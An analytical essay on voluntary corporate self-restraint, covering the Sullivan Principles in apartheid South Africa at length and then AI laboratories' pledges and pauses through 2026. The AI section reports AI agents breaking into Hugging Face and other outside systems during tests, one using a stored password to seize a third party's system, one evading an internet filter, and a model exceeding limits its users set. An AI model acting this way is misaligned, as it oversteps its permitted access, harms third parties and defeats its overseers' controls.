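Stack had more freedom than most chief executives. He and his relatives held a class of Dick's shares with extra votes, which gave them voting control. Google's founders had similar control when they stopped censoring search results in China. When the National Center for Public Policy Research planned to attack the gun policy at a shareholder meeting in 2024, it had no prospect of winning a vote against the family. CVS had no controlling shareholder, so its managers had to persuade investors that giving up tobacco would not hurt profits. This helps explain why they announced the decision with an unchanged forecast, while Stack could speak openly about losing customers for good.

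Tobacco was unusually profitable for CVS, while Dick's made thin margins on guns and valued them mainly because hunters bought other things on the same trip. Both companies stood to lose more than the sales of the product. Before acting, CVS estimated the additional loss at $500 million a year. Dick's loss was harder to predict because the company kept selling hunting guns and some angry hunters stopped shopping there anyway.

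Each company could replace what it gave up. CVS could offer its stores to insurers, employers and doctors, who found them more attractive without cigarettes. Dick's had no similar buyers to attract by dropping the rifles, so it filled the space with ordinary sports equipment and built larger stores with climbing walls and batting cages. Local gun dealers could not have done the same, because they had little else to sell.

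## American companies and the Sullivan Principles in South Africa

American companies in South Africa had a harder choice than CVS and Dick's, which each dropped a product and kept running the same shops. The choice was harder because critics objected to the terms on which the companies employed people, and South African law set many of those terms. Apartheid, the system of racial segregation that South Africa enforced from 1948 to 1994, denied black Africans the vote and controlled where they could live and work. The government could reserve skilled jobs for white workers. A 1956 labour law excluded black Africans from its definition of an employee, so they could not bargain through registered unions, and they could not legally strike. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (Webb, 2023) cites a survey of 50,000 workers in which unskilled black workers earned a quarter as much as unskilled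 white workers.

About 350 American companies had operations in South Africa in the late 1970s. A company that objected to apartheid could stay and treat its workers better than the law required, or it could leave. Staying let it keep most of its profit, while leaving meant giving up that profit and handing the workers over to whoever took over the business.

### Polaroid's experiment

In 1970 Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, two black employees of the instant camera maker Polaroid in Massachusetts, discovered that the South African government was using the company's equipment to make photographs for the passbooks that black people had to carry. They called for a boycott of Polaroid. In January 1971 the company announced what it called an experiment, in which it would stop selling its identification system to the government, press its South African distributor to raise black workers' pay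 and train them for better jobs, and give money to black education.

Polaroid had no factory in South Africa, so its promise not to supply the government depended on a distributor it did not own. In November 1977 the *Boston Globe* reported that the distributor had been secretly supplying the government. Polaroid ended the arrangement, and the experiment collapsed as a result. Leaving cost Polaroid little because South Africa provided only a small part of its sales.

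### Sullivan's code

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, helped organise a consumer boycott there in 1962 that pushed 300 business owners to promise jobs to black workers. In 1971 he became the first black director of General Motors (GM), and he soon called on the company to leave South Africa, where it had operated since 1926. GM refused, and Sullivan wrote a code of conduct as an alternative to withdrawal. *Black Power in the Boardroom* (Levy, 2019) traces his dealings with GM.

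Sullivan launched the code on 1 March 1977 with twelve companies. They promised to desegregate their canteens, toilets and other facilities, treat all employees fairly, and give equal pay for equal or comparable work. They also promised to train black workers for supervisory, clerical and technical jobs "in substantial numbers", promote more of them into management, and improve employees' lives outside work, including their housing, schooling and health. The code did not mention trade unions, partly because executives objected. Many executives still thought Sullivan was going too far. Mobil's president warned him that interfering in another country's affairs would invite a confrontation between governments.

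Sullivan made the code stricter over time. In 1979 he asked companies to recognise registered unions that represented black workers. In December 1984 the signatories unanimously adopted a seventh principle, which committed them to "working to eliminate laws and customs that impede social, economic, and political justice" (Boston University, *The Sullivan Principles*). That meant lobbying the South African government, something the companies had avoided. An executive who helped draft the principle said the political atmosphere had probably made its adoption easier, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985).

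### Grades, fees and the companies that dropped out

From 1978 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the signatories and published the results. By 1984, according to *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (Huber, 1984), companies had to answer a 55-page questionnaire, have an accountant check the financial answers, and pay between $1,000 and $7,000 a year, depending on their worldwide sales. Some spent more than $100,000 on the paperwork. Huber wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and opposed making the code compulsory.

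The grades were crude. Reid Weedon, who ran the system at Arthur D. Little, admitted he was "comparing apples and potatoes". Companies could earn points for building classrooms without providing qualified teachers, according to a Mobil manager who chaired the signatories' support unit. Loctite, which made fasteners, failed in 1982 partly because it had paid some workers $10 less than Sullivan's required minimum wage, which was well above the local minimum. Loctite said these workers were two partially disabled employees it had inherited with its subsidiary.

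In 1983 the organisers dropped 30 of the 146 signatories, many of which had refused to pay the fee or report. Loctite's general counsel called the fee "low-grade blackmail", though the code was voluntary and Loctite did leave. Leaving was risky because newsletters for investors printed the grades, and some universities and pension funds used them to decide which companies' shares to sell. A company that failed Sullivan's test might lose shareholders, whereas PhRMA could only leave a drug company off a list that few people read.

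### What changed at work

In *One Step--in the Wrong Direction*, Schmidt (1982) used Arthur D. Little's own report of October 1981 to argue that the code had achieved very little. By then 144 companies had signed. According to the report, 95% of those responding had desegregated all their facilities, and all of those responding paid every race on the same scale. Schmidt replied that black and white workers seldom did the same jobs, so they often had no occasion to share a locker room or pay scale. The table gives her figures for the signatories' workforce.

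| Kind of job | Share of African workers | Share of white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled or semi-skilled | 72% | 3% |
| Supervisor | 3% | 13% |
| Professional | 0.3% | 10% |
| Manager | 0.1% | 13% |

Companies were not training enough people to change this. Out of 39,183 African employees, 247 were training to be supervisors, professionals or managers. Between 1979 and 1981 the share of supervisory trainees who were not white fell from 72% to 42%.

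Pay moved faster. Wages for workers who were not white rose 7 percentage points more than white workers' wages in the year to June 1981. But the absolute gap could still widen, because white workers started from much higher wages. In South African manufacturing as a whole, they earned 4.3 times as much as Africans in 1979. If a white worker earning 430 gets a 10% raise and an African worker earning 100 gets 17%, the gap grows from 330 to 356. At those rates, the two wages would take about 24 years to become equal.

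Of the responding companies, 99% said they supported their employees' right to join a union. Other sources told Schmidt that in 1980 only Ford and Kellogg had signed contracts with African unions.

Webb judges the code more favourably, though she agrees that it did little to threaten apartheid. She interviewed people who had been organising workers at the time. Pat Horn, who taught factory workers to read, recalled that employees of American companies and signatories generally seemed better off than those of South African firms. Unionists also used the code as leverage in negotiations, and they picked out multinational companies because unions abroad could put pressure on the parent company. But foreign firms may have been easier targets even without the code. A survey of 282 firms had found them more willing than South African ones to accept unions, and Webb's source for it dates from 1975,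 two years before the code. Sullivan's 1979 clause on unions also followed the law, coming four months after a government commission had recommended that black workers be allowed into registered unions.

By 1983 the companies had spent more than $78 million on schools, training, housing and health. The *Christian Science Monitor*'s "US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups" put the total at about $200 million by the end of 1986. In 1983 signatories spent $22.4 million, or about $340 for each South African they employed, and the *New York Times* put the previous year's spending at over 5% of operating earnings. Michael Sinclair, who had worked on community projects in South Africa for nearly ten years, still thought the net effect was "almost negligible" and blamed the donors' attitude. Pace College, an American-funded high school in Soweto, had excellent facilities but closed in 1986 after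 becoming a political target. Local people complained that it taught mainly commercial subjects, admitted only black pupils, and still had no black headmaster after five years.

The code also reached few people. Its signatories employed 0.6% of African workers in 1981, and the share would still have been small if every American company had signed. In 1984 signatories employed about 66,000 South Africans and other American firms about 33,000, together about 1% of a workforce of 9.4 million.

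### The charge that the code was a shield

Opponents of apartheid in the United States wanted companies to leave South Africa, and pressed universities, churches and pension funds to divest from any that stayed, meaning to sell their shares. The Sullivan Principles gave investors the milder option of keeping shares in companies with good grades under the code and selling the rest. Grossman and Sharpe (1986) examined both options in *Financial Implications of South African Divestment* and found that selling only the companies that did not comply with the Principles ruled out a relatively small part of the market.

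In 1985, Multinational Monitor surveyed the 50 largest American industrial companies. All but two of those operating in South Africa had signed the Principles, and most were quick to mention that they had signed and received high grades. FOSATU, a federation of South African unions, said the Principles "merely serve as camouflage for employers". Desmond Tutu, then general secretary of the South African Council of Churches, told Schmidt, "We do not want apartheid to be made more comfortable."

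Schmidt was a campaigner looking for critics, so her interviews cannot show what most black South Africans thought. But calling for sanctions was a serious crime in South Africa, and the people she quotes took a risk by speaking that no defender of the companies took.

Her strongest argument is about what a company had to do if it stayed. American firms held 33% of the South African market for motor vehicles, 44% for petroleum products and 70% for computers. A 1980 law let the government designate certain plants as "key points", which had to cooperate with the army during unrest. A company could follow Sullivan's principles, for example by integrating its canteen, and still have to help guard its plant against its own workers' protests.

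The Sullivan Principles did protect the companies that signed them, but only on certain conditions. Without the code, some of these companies might have left South Africa sooner, but others would probably have stayed and spent nothing. The grades that protected signatories also exposed other companies, which the cigarette makers' code never did.

### From voluntary code to law

Sullivan himself did not trust companies to keep following the code voluntarily. "Companies have no social conscience; they have balance sheets," he told a House subcommittee in 1981, and he asked Congress to make the Principles compulsory. The bill he supported would have made most of them law, banned new American investment in South Africa, and set fines of up to $1 million.

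GM and Ford, which had both signed the Principles, opposed making them law. GM said the Principles were "all the more impressive because of their voluntary nature". Although a law would have imposed the code on their American competitors, it would not have covered their Japanese, German or South African ones, and the investment ban would have applied only to Americans. The Reagan administration also preferred to keep the code voluntary. In March 1984 the secretary of state, George Shultz, urged companies that had not signed to do so without delay, warning that many Americans wanted the government to act. According to Huber, only five new companies had joined by that September.

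In September 1985, with Congress close to passing sanctions, Reagan issued an executive order that required American companies with more than a small number of employees in South Africa to follow fair labour standards much like Sullivan's. In October 1986 Congress overrode his veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. The act banned new investment in South Africa and many South African imports, and it required American companies with more than 25 employees there to follow a similar labour code. A company that ignored the code would lose the government's help in marketing its exports.

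The code's workplace rules therefore fit best under "held once law bound rivals". The fit is loose because the penalty was mild and the law bound only American rivals. The code had lost a fifth of its signatories in one year while it was voluntary.

### Sullivan's deadline

In 1985 Sullivan gave the code two more years, saying that he would call on American companies to leave if the government had not dismantled apartheid by 31 May 1987. Like DuPont's pledge over CFCs, his was conditional, but it named a date and a condition that anyone could check. He kept it on 3 June 1987, when he said that "the main pillars of apartheid still remain" and asked every American company to leave within nine months, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reported. He also asked for an American trade embargo and measures against any country that moved in to fill the gap.

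Sullivan's pledge did not bind the signatories. A council of 104 chief executives said it regretted his call and that their companies would keep following the Principles for as long as they did business in South Africa. Its co-chairman, Allan Murray of Mobil, said they would "have to carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan".

More than 100 American companies sold their South African subsidiaries in the eighteen months before Sullivan's appeal, and GM and IBM announced their departures within a day of each other in October 1986. Moral objections were only part of the reason. GM said its business there had been losing money for several years. In *South Africa*, an argument for total divestment, Harrington claimed that most operations in the country were no longer profitable, and that a future majority government might make companies pay for having stayed. If he was right, many of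 these exits made business sense and are poor examples of self-restraint.

At the end of 1987 Congress made it more expensive for American companies to stay in South Africa by ending the credit for income tax paid there. American companies can normally subtract the income tax they pay abroad from what they owe at home. Suppose a subsidiary earned 100 and paid 50 in South African tax. Before the change it owed nothing more, because the 50 exceeded the American tax of 34. Afterwards it owed 34% of the remaining 50, or 17, and kept 33 instead of 50. This worked like the fine in the first section's example, except that foreign competitors did not pay it. Murray's own company sold its South African business in 1989 and blamed the tax.

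### Plants under new owners

A company that sold its subsidiary usually left the plant running. GM's South African managers bought its business there, renamed it Delta Motor Corporation and went on building GM models under licence. IBM's subsidiary also passed to local owners, who kept selling IBM computers. Coca-Cola moved its concentrate plant to neighbouring Swaziland, and its drinks stayed on sale in South Africa.

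In cases like these, leakage was close to 100% when measured by factory output. Schmidt had argued that American technology mattered far more to the government than American payrolls did, and licensing kept that technology available. Because the new owners were South African, they did not have to follow the American labour code. Sullivan said he had agonised over what would happen to black workers. He hoped companies would sell to buyers who promoted equal opportunity, and he asked companies to reconsider moving to neighbouring countries.

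The companies' withdrawal from South Africa, which many opponents of apartheid had asked for, also put their charitable money at risk. Coca-Cola, IBM and GM promised to honour their existing commitments for a few years, but by December 1986 smaller companies were giving very little. As a result, community groups that opposed apartheid faced a financial crisis.

GM returned in 1997, three years after the first election open to all races, by buying 49% of Delta, the business it had sold. It later bought the rest. Returning was easy partly because Delta was still making GM's cars.

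### What leaving cost shareholders

Economists have tried to measure the cost of withdrawal with event studies, which compare a share's price movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the market's change that day. If a share that normally moves in line with the market rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, economists attribute the other 2% to the announcement.

Studies of how withdrawing from South Africa affected companies' share prices contradict one another. Meznar, Nigh and Kwok (1994), in *Effect of Announcements of Withdrawal from South-Africa on Stockholder Wealth*, found that shares fell significantly when companies said they were leaving, and fell most for those that left early. Posnikoff (1997), in *Disinvestment from South Africa*, found a significant rise, especially over the two or three days around the announcement. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in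 *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, looked at announcements of political pressure as well as withdrawals and found little discernible effect from either. They thought the companies' business in South Africa was too small. They also found weak evidence that institutions, such as pension funds, held more of a company's shares after it left.

McWilliams and Siegel (1997) obtained the data behind the 1994 result from Meznar and reanalysed them. After they corrected what they saw as errors of method, the fall was no longer statistically significant, according to a summary by TIAS, a Dutch business school. Meznar, Nigh and Kwok (1998), in *Announcements of withdrawal from South Africa revisited*, replied that the results depend on when in the debate a company announced its exit. Astvansh, Eshghi and colleagues (2025), who discuss the South African exits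 alongside later ones from Russia, still cite the 1994 study as evidence that shareholders may punish a company for leaving. Siming (2026) attributes the conflicting results to differences in method, since the studies define withdrawal differently, a single date for it is hard to find, and share prices are measured over different periods.

Small stakes would explain much of this. If a company earned 1% of its profits in South Africa and gave up the business without payment, its shares should fall by about 1%, a normal daily movement for many shares. Other news in the same few days could turn that fall into a rise. Meznar and colleagues' finding about early leavers is still worth taking seriously, because it fits what the companies said. Those that left before the pressure became intense were probably giving up more than those that left in 1986, when the business was doing badly and boycotts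 had made it a nuisance.

### Whether it hurt apartheid

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan also found little effect on South Africa's own financial markets. According to the Daily Bruin (2014), Welch told students that even the 1986 act, with its trade and lending restrictions, "still seemed to have zero effect economically", and that the Johannesburg Stock Exchange had shown no significant change. A student campaigning for divestment from fossil fuels replied that divestment is a political tool and should not be judged as an economic one.

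Welch provides good evidence against the claim that selling shares deprived apartheid of money, because each share had a buyer, as did most of the plants. That evidence is less relevant to lending. In 1985 American banks refused to renew their loans to South African borrowers, and that September the government suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt. Local buyers could not replace foreign credit as easily as GM's managers replaced GM. The banks also had a commercial reason to leave, since the country was in turmoil and they wanted their money back.

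A share index would not register the student's kind of effect either, because it follows investors' expectations of profit. The government released Nelson Mandela in 1990 and held an election open to all races in 1994, after years of strikes and uprisings at home and growing isolation abroad. Share prices cannot show how much American companies' departure added to that isolation.

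## AI laboratories' own limits, 2018–2026

The companies that signed the Sullivan Principles were addressing a visible harm. AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have mostly promised restraint to prevent harms that might come later, such as a system helping someone make a biological weapon. By the spring of 2026, two of their best-known promises were no longer in force. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies then paused some of their work.

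### Google's promise about weapons

In 2017 Google started work on Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. Google said it would let the contract lapse, and on 7 June 2018 Sundar Pichai published *AI at Google*, a set of principles that listed four kinds of technology the company would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai said Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

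Google's refusal was unconditional, whereas DuPont's pledge on CFCs depended on proof of harm. But apart from weapons, Google's refusal covered only technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and Google decided for itself what that included.

Keeping the promise cost little at first. According to emails that The Intercept published in 2018, Google expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year, about 0.2% of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet. That October Google also dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

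Rivals did not follow. Microsoft and Amazon defended selling to the military that autumn, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main contractor on Maven. No law or treaty limited any of them. Since the Pentagon continued Maven, leakage in this case was probably close to 100%.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not build. Demis Hassabis, who then ran its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but names nothing it will refuse to build. Human Rights Watch said the change showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law.

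Google could have made the same argument about competition in 2018, but by 2025 its rivals had moved closer to the military. In 2024 OpenAI lifted its general ban on military uses, Meta opened its models to American national security agencies, and Anthropic agreed to supply those agencies through Palantir. The employees who had won the promise had also lost influence. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Five months after Google dropped the promise, the Defense Department gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The promise had lasted six years and eight months while rivals were free to do the work.

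### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of rules for training and releasing ever larger models, in September 2023. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs, and set safeguards against misuse and theft for each level. It promised to test a model each time its effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, or after three months if that came sooner. It also promised to pause training or delay release if a model was reaching a level whose safeguards were not ready.

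This conditional pledge was far more precise than DuPont's because it specified what to measure and how often. Anthropic still ran the tests and judged the results. It also left itself an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was near.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company applied its third safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Shortly before the release, however, the company narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

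Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It replaced the old rule with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that no company could meet the highest security levels alone, and that American politics had turned against regulation, which it had hoped its example would encourage.

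Not all critics thought the reasoning was bad. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, told TIME that the change showed methods of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A harsher objection is that Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Models then were well short of the dangerous levels, so the promise restricted the company little. Keeping it became expensive only as models approached those levels, and the company then changed it.

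One reader put Anthropic's case in numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and 60% when anyone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. But the 20-point gap overstates Anthropic's contribution, because Anthropic might not build it first even if it stays in the race. If it has a 40% chance of being first, the overall chance of things going right is 68% with Anthropic in the race and 60% without it, a difference of 8 points.

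The conclusion also depends on how Anthropic's presence affects the other companies. If its competition made all of them hurry, and this cut the chance of success with Anthropic in the race by 10 points to 58%, leaving would be better. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety pushes others to race as well. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect. The argument justifies staying in the race only for someone who already believes that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, as Anthropic is bound to believe.

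The pause pledge "collapsed" after two years and five months, and Anthropic had never announced a pause under it.

### OpenAI's pauses

Both companies stopped some work later that year. The table gives the main announcements and what prompted them.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
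| 31 August | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Its models entered outside systems |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter |
| 28 September (press report) | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests |
| 26 October and 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, by its own account |

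In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills. Kahn (2026) reported OpenAI's two-week pause on the day the company gave its details. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but restarted it on 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

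The August pause therefore ended on schedule, but the September one had no set end date. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run evaded a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, so the company would again judge whether its own condition had been met. Mowshowitz was already anticipating a GPT-6.2 Astra in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an autumn review of Anthropic's finances. This is weak evidence that work had resumed.

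Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits its users set. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October.

These pauses only partly fit the definition of self-restraint. Breaking into another company's computers is generally illegal, so a company that stops work after its agents have done so is partly protecting itself from the law, as the drug makers were when they wrote their code. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to holding back a faulty product. When an agent oversteps, the customer who hired it suffers first, and few businesses would pay for an agent that did so. Still, OpenAI gave up a release it could probably have sold, before any law required it to.

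In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. A week later, on 19 September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering a launch to counter Astra's momentum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's latest incident.

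According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in October that four of its models had reached real computer systems during test sessions of 10 to 34 hours. A mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. One early model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of a third party's system. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier training.

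Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called such slowdowns a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

OpenAI kept to its two-week pause in August while its rivals carried on, but that is too short to count as a case of a company holding to a limit alone. Its hold on GPT-6.1 Astra is still in place as far as OpenAI has announced, though a newer model may make it irrelevant.

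### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes his earlier call for a slower industry and what Anthropic had done since. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, which means making it behave as its developers and users intend. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. If the work is not good enough by January, Anthropic will extend the delay.

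Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists Anthropic's other measures. The company is holding back the general release of some new models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests. It is moving more than 100 technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

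For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. Safety work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The wait, which Amodei calls an experiment, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

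Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the risk factors of its prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes the passage, in which the company said it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to guard its weights against theft. The company also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue. NDTV reported that Anthropic had "paused training", but the company had put off the start.

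Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's critical essay, dates that filing to 26 October and treats the two announcements as one delay. This is very likely right, since the length, the kind of model and the main reason all match. Only Amodei's essay gives alignment as a reason. The company had presented the delay to investors as a risk, and five weeks later the delay was presented as an example of leadership on safety.

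How much Anthropic loses by the delay is hard to estimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up half its lead. The loss of sales comes later and is not yet visible, because the delay does not affect models already on the market, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

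According to figures Mowshowitz cites, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. If all this growth depended on new models and each later model arrived six weeks late, revenue would, by a rough calculation, run about 16% below where it would otherwise have been. The true loss is probably much smaller, because better selling and more computing power also bring growth, and the company may recover some of the time. It could be larger if customers left for good. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford either loss.

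Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". In October, according to Tech Trenches, he gave the example of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic had held back from February to June. He thought the delay had lost the company much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

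### What rivals and investors did

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was speeding up. It had released four new Gemini models in recent months, one of them in November, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as the laboratory's head in August, credited the faster progress to AI systems that help develop their successors, though he said people would have to keep overseeing the process. Anthropic's 14-day rule is meant to slow that process, and Kavukcuoglu's interview appeared within a day of Amodei's essay.

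Anthropic depends on the same process. METR studied the company from inside between August and October and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of help from AI. Constantin notes that in the weeks before the essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Before version 3.0 of its policy, the company would have had to stop if it reached a threshold without the matching safeguards. In November it chose to delay and decided how long the delay would last.

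Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. He concluded that, apart from accepting outside evaluators, the company would slow down only if the industry did. The six weeks go a little further than that. They came when Anthropic, in his judgement, had the best model on the market, the situation in which it had kept open the possibility of pausing.

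Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had sold them at $83. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, linked the rise to the announcement.

The rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so those funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches reports that the shares were up about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the gain came later in the day. The event studies of South Africa compared a share with its usual behaviour, but Anthropic's shares were only on their seventh day of trading and had no usual behaviour yet. Investors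 could also have read about the delay in October, so some of its effect may already have been in the price. At most, the figures support the conclusion that investors did not think a six-week delay would do serious damage.

### Who could check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company need not disclose when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches' main objection is that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and will decide when its own safeguards are good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Google's withdrawal from Chinese search was much easier to check, because anyone could type in a query.

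There are some reasons to believe the delay was real. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits and penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Another reader of the same post thought an employee would expose a sham. The reassignment of staff to safety work would also be hard to fake, because so many people would know about it. None of this shows how much the delay cost, or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

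The 14-day rule is harder still to check. Anthropic draws the line between research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer, and the same experiment can do both. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge where a project falls. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-level access, who could in principle confirm both the rule and the January date. But it has not said that anyone will log which jobs use a new model or publish the record. Such access also has limits. In METR's study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

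As of 3 December, Anthropic still planned to start in January. The delay, the 14-day rule and the hold on releases are all "still running".

### Pledges the laboratories made together

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, protect unreleased weights and help people recognise AI-generated material. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments included no penalties and no promise to stop any activity. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

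The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Amodei notes that the signatories also endorsed steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised on its own two weeks earlier. He sees such imitation as evidence for what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in it.

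On the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company would rather never build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than lose control of it. They asked every leading laboratory to promise the same. Tech Trenches points out that they gave no threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Amodei's essay includes a similar promise. He thinks a halt to AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he adds that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be safe, "we would stop". Like DuPont in 1975, each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

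Amodei does not think such promises are enough and wants legal standards that bind every company at the frontier. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Tech Trenches cites against the 14-day rule. His outline for a federal law consists of risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and power for regulators to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

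In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill on Capitol Hill. As Tech Trenches describes it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change the wording on state laws. The November outline is much stricter, but Amodei did not name a bill, sponsor or committee for its main proposal, a speed limit.

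## How to tell a costly commitment from a cheap pledge

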